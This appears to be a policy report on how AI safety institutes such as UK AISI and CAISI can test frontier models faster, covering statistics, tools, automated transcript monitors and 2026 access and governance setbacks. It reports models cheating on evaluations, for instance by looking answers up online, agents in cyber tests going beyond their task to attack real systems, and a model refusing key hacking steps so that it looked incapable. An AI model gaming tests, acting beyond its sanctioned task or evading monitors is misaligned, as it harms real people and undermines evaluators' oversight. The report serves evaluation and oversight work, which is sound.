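An institute can gain more time by doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier version of the model. UK AISI has some experience testing early versions. A November 2025 post listed by AISI reported alignment tests on a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5.

Testing an early version of a model is risky because the developer may keep training it afterwards. If the final version gains an ability that the early one lacked, the institute's report will understate the risk. If the developer strengthens the safeguards, the report may describe attacks that no longer work. The first error is worse, because it could lead the developer to release a dangerous model with too little protection.

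The obvious check is to run the same tasks on both versions and compare the results task by task. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, give the standard error of such a comparison as

SD / √N,

where SD is the standard deviation of the differences in score and N is the number of tasks.

Suppose an institute runs 100 tasks once each on an early and a final version of a model. Both versions get the same result on 90 tasks, only the final version solves eight, and only the early version solves two. The final version scores 6 percentage points higher. The standard deviation of the per-task differences is about 0.31, so the standard error is about 3.1 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 12 points. Comparing only the two average scores would give a much wider interval, from about −8 to +20 points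 if the versions solved around half the tasks.

Even the better method can't show that these two versions are practically the same. An average can hide the fact that one of the eight newly solved tasks might be the dangerous one, so staff would have to look at each of the eight and attack the final safeguards again. Testing two versions takes more computing and labour than testing one, so a proxy mainly saves calendar time.

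### How many attempts are enough?

Language models give different answers to the same question, so evaluators repeat each task. For a model that succeeds at a rate p in n independent attempts, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many attempts, because n is under a square root. The table shows this for a model that succeeds half the time. The last column is for a model that has failed every attempt, and gives the highest success rate consistent with those failures at 95% confidence.

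| Attempts | Margin of error at 50% success | Highest plausible rate after no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points | 26% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 3% |
| 400 | ±5 points | 0.7% |
| 1,600 | ±2.5 points | 0.2% |

Ten failures in a row are weak evidence that a model can't do something. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, an evaluator needs 59 attempts if the model succeeds once in 20 tries, and 299 if it succeeds once in 100.

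Repeating the same tasks also stops helping after a while, because repetition averages out the model's randomness but not the differences between tasks. Abbas and colleagues advise evaluators to stop adding repetitions once the remaining randomness is small compared with those differences. Suppose scores on 100 tasks have a variance of 0.15 between tasks and 0.10 within each task. One attempt at each task gives a standard error of 5.0 percentage points, five attempts give 4.1, and ten give 4.0. This is probably why the joint exercise of July 2025 gained so little from making ten attempts instead of five.

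### How optstop decides when to stop

Most evaluations run every task the same number of times, even long after some results are clear. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool the UK institute has released for free. It calculates how uncertain the results are as they arrive and stops the parts of the test whose results are already precise.

It expresses uncertainty as a credible interval, a range that should contain the model's true success rate with a chosen probability, given the results so far and the assumptions of the statistical model. The default probability is 97%. optstop tracks these intervals at two levels:

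1. **Single tasks.** After each attempt, it updates the interval for that task. When the interval is narrow enough, it stops repeating the task.
2. **Groups of tasks.** A group is usually one model's attempts at one benchmark. When the interval for the average score is narrow enough, optstop stops testing the whole group and skips any tasks that remain.

By the time optstop checks a group, it may have tried some tasks ten times and others only twice. It combines them with a hierarchical Bayesian model, so called because attempts belong to tasks and tasks belong to a group. For pass/fail tests, the model assumes that

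log-odds of success on a task = μ + σz.

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance gives zero. μ is the average for the group, σ measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty, and z is the position of one task relative to the others. The model begins with broad assumptions about μ and σ and revises them as results come in. It pulls the estimate for a task with only two attempts towards the group's average, while the estimate for a task with many attempts depends mostly on that task's own results.

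Either of two rules can end the test early. Under the precision rule, optstop stops when the interval is narrower than a target width set by the evaluator. A target of 0.05 means the score is precise to within 2.5 percentage points either way. The stabilisation rule covers cases where reaching the target would take an impractical number of attempts. optstop fits a straight line to the interval's recent widths and stops when the line is almost flat and not becoming steeper. The interval may still be wide when a test ends this way, so the score is hard to interpret without it. If neither rule applies, the test runs to its planned end.

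A run of failures can make the interval misleadingly narrow, because a rare success may not have happened yet. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore requires the interval to be narrower than one-fifth of the target, or 0.01 for a target of 0.05. The tool is also five times stricter about what counts as a flat line.

Evaluators have to run tasks in random order, or the early results may come mostly from easy tasks. Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, can shuffle the tasks but does not by default.

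Evaluators can also save attempts by giving each model only the most informative tasks. Pilditch cites work by Li and colleagues that cut the number of tasks needed by up to 90% this way. But unlike optstop, such methods usually need a bank of tasks whose difficulty is already known, which may not exist for a new safety test.

### What the 57–97% saving means

The main test covered nine settings, combining three types of scoring with three levels of performance (low, medium and high). The pass/fail settings used public benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge with two older OpenAI models. The others used a public writing benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each setting had 200 tasks (198 in one case) and ten attempts per task, or about 2,000 attempts. Pilditch ran every attempt and then calculated where optstop would have stopped. He also tried some smaller designs.

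| Design | Scoring | Attempts saved |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, 10 attempts each | Pass/fail | 59–84% |
| 200 tasks, 10 attempts each | Ratings from 0 to 10 | 57–92% |
| 200 tasks, 10 attempts each | Continuous scores | 93–97% |
| 100 tasks, 5 attempts each | Pass/fail | 46–52% |
| 100 tasks, 5 attempts each | Continuous scores | 80% |
| 500 attempts in total | Ratings from 0 to 10 | 27% |

In the main test, stopping early changed the score by an average of 0.6 points out of 100 and never by more than 2.2. Pilditch also tested whether the full and shortened results were equivalent. This test was inconclusive in three of the nine settings, but an analysis of all nine together found almost no difference.

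In simulations of the pass/fail model, optstop's intervals were meant to contain the true value 94% of the time but did so only about 80% of the time. An institute that used optstop for an important decision should probably set a tighter target than it thinks it needs, which would reduce the saving.

The safeguard for rare successes had no effect on the main test, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time. Pilditch checked it separately on artificial data with a true success rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 attempts and estimated the rate at 2.7%. With it, the tool continued for 910 attempts and estimated 0.8%. But in this check the safeguard applied to any estimate below 10%, while the default threshold is 1%. With the default, an early estimate of 2.7% might not have triggered it. An evaluator looking for a rare but dangerous ability would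 be wise to raise the threshold.

Savings on UK AISI's hacking tests could well be much smaller than 57%, because those tests use fewer attempts. Optstop needed 815 attempts before stopping in the pass/fail setting with a success rate near 50%. UK AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks total only 355 attempts, at five each, and Zero Energy is a single task that GPT-6.2 Astra attempted 12 times. AISI's *Optimal stopping* accepts that smaller designs may save fewer attempts, but points out that saving even a few can be worth a lot when each is long and expensive.

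Running a test in batches so that it can stop early can also make it take longer. If an institute starts 12 runs of 15.4 hours together, they all finish in about 15 hours, leaving none to cancel. Starting four at a time would let it stop after the first batch, but running all three batches would take about 46 hours. This makes optstop better suited to large question sets than to long agent tasks in a four-day window. Stopping early is still a safer way to save computing than a low token cap, which makes capable models look weaker than they are.

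Saving computing doesn't necessarily let an institute test more models. In the capacity estimate for a team of 30, halving the computing per test would raise the number of deep tests only from 4.5 to 5.5 a year and would not allow more light tests, because the team would run out of staff time.

AISI suggests that evaluators first try optstop on finished tests, then run it in the background without stopping any tests, and only then let it end tests early. The institute says it has been "exploring" its own uses for the tool, so it may not yet rely on it in pre-deployment tests.

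### Shared software

Inspect, which UK AISI made public in the spring of 2024, handles the parts of an evaluation that are much the same every time. It sends tasks to the model, gives agents their tools, scores the answers and keeps a detailed record. CAISI also runs its evaluations on Inspect, and METR has built its own testing platform on top of it.

A companion collection, Inspect Evals, had more than 70 ready-made tests in July 2025 and more than 200 by June 2026, according to UK AISI. AISI has also published a guide to the rest of its system, including how to isolate dangerous code and control what researchers spend on models. The system took two years to build, so a new institute that follows the guide could avoid a lot of engineering. For hacking tests, AISI offers Inspect Cyber, which standardises the simulated networks and scripts that developers used to create from scratch each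 time.

This mostly saves labour before the testing window. The best evidence of how much comes from Apollo Research, which tried Inspect for three months and then gave up its own software. It said Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves". This is a plausible estimate from an experienced user, not a measurement.

Somebody still has to check that each shared test works. Abbas and colleagues, who maintain Inspect Evals, run leading models on part of each new test and expect the scores to be within 5% of the original results. Larger differences are fairly common, because researchers often don't publish their exact settings. Contributors also read the logs to make sure models aren't failing because of a broken tool. To save money, they often check only 10–20% of the tasks or spend at most $100, so they could miss a rare fault. They have to repeat the manual checks whenever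 the test changes.

A mistake in a shared test can affect everyone who uses it. The ready-made tests are also public, so an institute still has to write its own secret tests for the most sensitive subjects.

### Automated grading

Automated grading could save a large amount of expert time. UK AISI's chemistry and biology questions produce at least 5,600 answers per model. If a person needed five minutes for each, grading them would take about 12 person-weeks, more than the eight assumed for a whole light test. Checking a random 5% by hand would take about three days. These estimates leave out the time needed to write the marking guides and to refine the grader's instructions, which takes several rounds.

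A 5% sample is enough to detect an unreliable grader but not to measure small errors. If people disagreed with the grader on 28 of the 280 answers they checked, the true rate of disagreement would probably be between 6.5% and 13.5%. The check may also need repeating for each new model, since a grader that works well on one model's answers could misgrade another's. AISI's *Science of Evaluations* lists a statistical method, published in July 2025, that uses the same data to measure a grader's reliability and answer the original research question.

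### Reading what the model did

Evaluators read transcripts, the records of a model's messages and actions, to learn why it succeeded or failed, which a score does not show. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* says that its tests produce thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long. If each transcript were 30 pages and a person read a page in two minutes, reading 1,000 of them would take about 27 person-weeks.

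Reading only a small sample of transcripts saves labour but is likely to miss rare cheating. CAISI found that models had succeeded by cheating, such as by looking up the answer online, in at least 0.3% of its transcripts from the Cybench hacking benchmark. If 1,000 transcripts included three such cases, someone who read 50 at random would have an 86% chance of missing all three.

CAISI therefore uses language models to read the transcripts. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three models review each transcript. The models receive a list of known ways to cheat, examples of what does and does not count, the result of the attempt and the intended solution. Each model gives a confidence score from 1 to 10 and identifies the messages that contain the evidence. CAISI averages the scores and counts an average of 5 or more as a detection.

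Getting automated review to work took a lot of human effort. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that staff began with AI reviewers that flagged too much, checked the results by hand and gradually refined the rules. The reviewers became much more reliable once they were given the intended solution. CAISI expects evaluators to keep using both automated and manual review.

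Simpler tools, such as keyword searches, can miss important evidence. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that did unexpectedly poorly on hacking tasks and, in several cases, had refused to carry out key steps. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many different ways. An evaluator who read no further would have concluded that the model was unable to do the work, when it had refused to do parts of it.

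Staff from UK AISI and CAISI contributed to the paper, which recommends checking any automated reader against human judgements. UK AISI also worked with the software organisation Meridian Labs to build Inspect Scout, and CAISI advised on its features. The tool can analyse thousands of transcripts in parallel.

Automated readers could save much labour by flagging which transcripts staff should check. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that UK AISI's monitor found cheating in 67 of GPT-5.4's 475 runs. Reading only those 67 would cut the number of transcripts staff read by 86%. But the monitor can miss cases, and AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* says that staff still review transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation AISI publishes, and that checking for cheating delays reliable results. So the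 monitor may have made the checks more thorough without making them much shorter.

Automated reading also uses computing. If three AI reviewers each read the 200,000-token transcript of the earlier 100-step run once, they would process 600,000 tokens. At the same price per token, this would raise the cost of the run with caching by nearly half, although an institute could use cheaper models for the reviews.

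### Can AI systems do more of the evaluators' work?

There is little public evidence from 2026 on saving time or labour in tasks other than grading and reading transcripts. In February, UK AISI introduced an automated technique for finding jailbreaks that work against the best-defended models, and CAISI used an automated search for better attacks in its assessment of GLM-5.2. Such tools could spare expert red teamers some repetitive work. In July, UK AISI described using frontier models to look for configuration errors in its research platform. In the autumn, it released Transect, which helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

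None of these examples seems to have a published figure for the hours saved. In all of them, people still make the hardest decisions, such as which risks to study and whether a result is alarming enough to tell the developer.

An AI evaluator may share weaknesses with the model it tests, especially if the same company made both. AISI also warns that its ways of detecting cheating may become less effective as models improve. An institute could measure the saving and the risk by giving the same transcripts to two groups of staff, one with the AI tool and one without, then comparing the hours they spent and the faults they found.

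## What delays tests besides shortages of staff and computing?

According to press reports, UK AISI lost early access to new American models for at least 17 days in the autumn of 2026. It had already paused its riskiest hacking tests for about eight weeks after a security failure of its own. CAISI seems to have kept testing, but it lost two directors and most of its freedom to publish. More staff might have shortened UK AISI's pause in hacking tests, but would not have prevented the other problems.

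### The interruption of UK access

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 to a group of American organisations only. According to ITPro, this was the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of its pre-release testing. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to the MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business and trade. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the time of the release that nobody outside the United States had the model.

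De Zoete added that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes his claim that the institute could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". This is a more modest aim than testing every important model, since an institute could achieve it while missing several releases.

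These facts are on the record, but the explanation comes mostly from unnamed officials. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, and neither the White House nor the companies immediately commented, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In public, the British government said only that the institute "continues to work closely" with the US government and the companies. Ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access to any model other than Mythos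 5.1.

The White House's request may not explain the missing Mythos model. Mint treats the model's absence as a sign that Anthropic was complying, but the launch came more than three weeks before Politico's story, and the date of the request does not seem to be public. Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of the Politico report, notes that when Anthropic announced the model, it said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad. So the government probably had some say over who got Mythos 5.1, whatever form its request took.

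The senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. This makes sense for a restricted model that is good at finding security flaws, but less so for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched two days before Politico's story. Giving British testers an early copy adds little danger when the public is about to get the same model, unless the testers' copy has its safeguards switched off. British officials instead told the Financial Times that they saw the Mythos decision as part of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

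The figure of 17 days comes from Cavanaugh and Camilleri. It matches the time between Politico's story and a Telegraph report of 11 October that access was returning, so it probably measures the gap between those stories. The interruption itself may have been longer, about 40 days if it began with Mythos 5.1. The AI minister confirmed on 12 October that testing was under way but did not say when access had resumed.

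Because of this interruption, UK AISI missed the chance to test Mythos 5.1 before its release and, if the reports are right, Opus 5.5 and the two smaller GPT-6 models too. The institute could still test those three as an ordinary customer after they went on sale, but that would reveal less about what they can do without safeguards. It could not test Mythos 5.1 even as a customer.

### The security pause at UK AISI

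UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people and organisations. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) covered the incident on 5 August. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026), dated 1 October, announced that most evaluation activity could resume that week. The pause therefore lasted about eight weeks, or longer if the institute stopped testing before it disclosed the incident.

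Before restarting, the institute tightened control over agents' internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. Several of its teams worked on this, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre.

There seems to be no published figure for the number of people or hours involved. If ten people spent eight weeks on the work, that would be 80 person-weeks, enough for ten light tests in the earlier capacity estimate and about 7% of the time that a team of 100 has for testing in a year. The work continued after the restart. The institute described its changes as a first phase, and some tests presumably stayed on hold, since it had resumed only "most" of them. On 23 October, AISI published a further investigation into why the model had behaved as it did.

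Some testing continued during the pause. UK AISI examined GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, probably during the pause, and reported on 28 September how the model behaved in simulated attacks. By November, it was running GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range. The Jakarta Post reports that work on the range took five months, including securing it for testing. If that work continued until shortly before the November test, it began around June, so staff kept building the range during the pause, when they could not run the riskiest tests.

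Developers can also suspend testing. Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* that Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations in the summer, after Claude models hacked real systems because of errors in another organisation's test environment. Anthropic resumed the evaluations on 31 August. If the pause applied to government testers, UK AISI could not have run these tests on unreleased Claude models for part of August, even if its own systems were ready.

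Anthropic now sets conditions for outsiders who test models with reduced cyber safeguards. Testers must run the models on isolated systems, with no internet access by default. They must also check the security of those systems beforehand and monitor the models throughout the test. An institute can set up and check the systems before a model arrives, but it has to do the monitoring during the testing window. Twelve attempts at Zero Energy, each of median length, would produce about 185 hours of activity to monitor. Software can do much of this, but a false alarm could interrupt an attempt that had already run for many hours.

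Isolation can also make a test less realistic. UK AISI had given its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Without internet access, a model might fail at a task it could do in the real world, and the institute would underestimate the danger. Staff could build a copy of the online tools an attacker uses, but that would add to the months of preparation.

A larger institute might have finished the repairs sooner. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, more than UK AISI's published total of just over 100 technical staff. But continuing the most dangerous tests before fixing the weakness would have been irresponsible for an institute of any size or budget.

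The pause and the loss of access overlapped in September, so adding them together would overstate the lost time. The pause would have prevented UK AISI from running its highest-risk hacking tests on Opus 5.5 before the launch on 22 September, even if Anthropic had supplied the model. The lack of access would have mattered more for tests the pause did not cover, such as those for biological risks.

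### CAISI's directors and publications

In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Chris Fall led the institute in the summer. According to ABC News, Burns's replacement resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was also CAISI's acting director.

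The White House was taking a larger part in managing the institute over the same period. In October, CNA, citing The Information, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage it six months earlier. They were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office reportedly made the request about British testers. In November, an Associated Press article published by ABC News cited two former officials who said CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

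Accounts differ on when CAISI stopped publishing its assessments, but the halt began in June. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that Cairncross and other officials had told the institute to stop while the administration put into effect an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June, the week before the article. On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let the research appear. His office reproduced the letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). ABC News reported that Congress started asking about the halt in August, but Budd's letter shows that at least one senator had raised it earlier.

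In July, after the order to stop publishing, CAISI still released its assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The White House may have restricted only reports on American models, or it may have allowed exceptions. Budd had praised CAISI's public work on Chinese models, but there is no evidence that his letter changed the policy. By November, the Associated Press was reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

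The restriction does not cover everything that NIST, the institute's parent agency, writes about AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, for example, describes a November NIST report on a workshop about AI incidents. CBS News reported that the White House finished its testing framework in August. The halt was meant to last while officials set up the new process, so it could have ended then, but it has continued.

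### Did CAISI test less?

The changes of director at CAISI and the planned transfer of three senior officials probably did not slow testing much at first. Hindustan Times in June and Transformer in July both cited unnamed people who said that CAISI was still testing models. But its last published total dates from May, so outsiders could not see a later fall. The changes may have slowed the work since then.

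CAISI has lost influence over government decisions about AI models. In 2026, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested one of them only days before Anthropic had to take it offline, and that Fall was briefed on its abilities. The test results apparently had little effect on the decision, which came out of a contest between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI also played little part when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6.

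Moving CAISI's leaders to the White House could give them more influence. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that they needed to be closer to decision-makers. Critics cited by the Associated Press worry that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Both could happen, and the public can't check while CAISI's assessments stay secret.

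Secrecy also affects other evaluators, including foreign institutes without early access. Budd argued that researchers outside government benefit from CAISI's findings. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends secrecy about the testing framework, arguing that nobody can yet certify a model as safe and that the framework's main use is to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which the government would want to keep private. This is a good reason to hide the details of an attack, but a weak one for withholding whole assessments. UK AISI publishes success rates and the main limitations of its tests without explaining how to repeat the attacks.

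### Does CAISI mainly lack money or authority?

There is a clear case for giving CAISI more money. It has perhaps a third of UK AISI's staff, and a team of about 30 could probably complete only four or five deep tests a year. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News. More testers would also make it easier to examine several models in the same week.

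Transformer argues that money alone would not be enough for CAISI. Even with a budget as large as its British counterpart's, it might not have the authority to do its job, because neither the government nor the companies have any legal duty to listen to it and no law sets out its responsibilities.

UK AISI complicates this argument because it also has little formal power, yet Transformer credits it with more influence across government, citing its work with other agencies and its staff's close government links. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Political trust can therefore partly substitute for legal authority, at least within the UK. However, it did not protect the institute from a decision made in Washington, and it can disappear quickly when leaders change.

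If the aim is to test more models, CAISI needs money, because legal authority wouldn't give about 30 people the time to do so. But a larger budget would not have saved Burns's job, lifted the ban on publishing or made the president's advisers wait for test results. The events of 2026 suggest that CAISI mainly lacks authority, or at least political backing. The shortages of money and authority also make each other worse, because good researchers may hesitate to join an institute whose director can lose the job within a week.

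The AI Security and Innovation Act would address part of this by putting CAISI's role into law. It would also order a study of moving the institute out of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, the Department of War or the State Department, because Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety. The Department of Energy already has national security facilities and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. A move would probably disrupt testing for a while, so it makes sense to study the idea first.

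### Would access rights or private auditors help?

A legal right of access would give UK AISI more leverage over a developer that did not want to cooperate, but it would help much less if the US government blocked access. Business Standard reports that earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. If Britain required a company to share a model and the US banned it from doing so, the company would probably obey the ban and, if necessary, keep the model out of Britain.

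An American law would be more effective, since the leading Western developers are American. CAISI already gets models from most of them, so the law would mainly help by letting it require enough time for testing, versions without safeguards, and access to models from companies that have not signed agreements. A law would not by itself provide the staff to run tests. The EU already has legal powers over models on its market, but it had apparently not completed a formal evaluation by November.

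Such a law is more likely under the new Congress, but it still wouldn't be easy to pass. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the November elections. A bill needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, which he thinks is probably achievable. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even with every Democrat in favor, an override would need about 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin suggests Congress could begin with narrower measures that both parties support, or attach AI rules to bills it has to pass anyway.

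Private auditors could add testers sooner and can pay more than the civil service. The broader bill that Obernolte and Trahan drafted, the Great American AI Act, would have CAISI license independent organisations to audit frontier models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. CAISI would need staff to supervise the auditors, which could take people away from testing at first. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a similar scheme for Britain, in which the national accreditation service could certify firms against requirements that UK AISI helped set. They also warn the institute against overstretching its technical staff.

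Private auditors would face the same obstacles to access as government institutes. No British firm could have tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, because Anthropic had given it only to American organisations. RUSI (2026), a report by a British defence think tank, examines the security risks of giving outside evaluators access to frontier models and calls for shared access tiers and better security controls. Those risks exist whether the evaluator is a company or a government.

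Private firms have made serious mistakes as well. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a supposedly isolated test environment, involving the security company Irregular, that could reach the public internet. An OpenAI model broke into a real website whose name happened to match that of a fictional target. Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems through outside test environments. Irregular said its customers' disclosures all traced back to one problem in a single test scenario.

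If many developers hired the same few auditors, one such fault could interrupt tests of several companies' models at once. The SC Media column recommends recording the exact set-up for every test, so that clients can check whether a fault affected their results. With that precaution, licensed auditors would be most useful in the United States, where CAISI already has access to most of the important models but too few people to test them.
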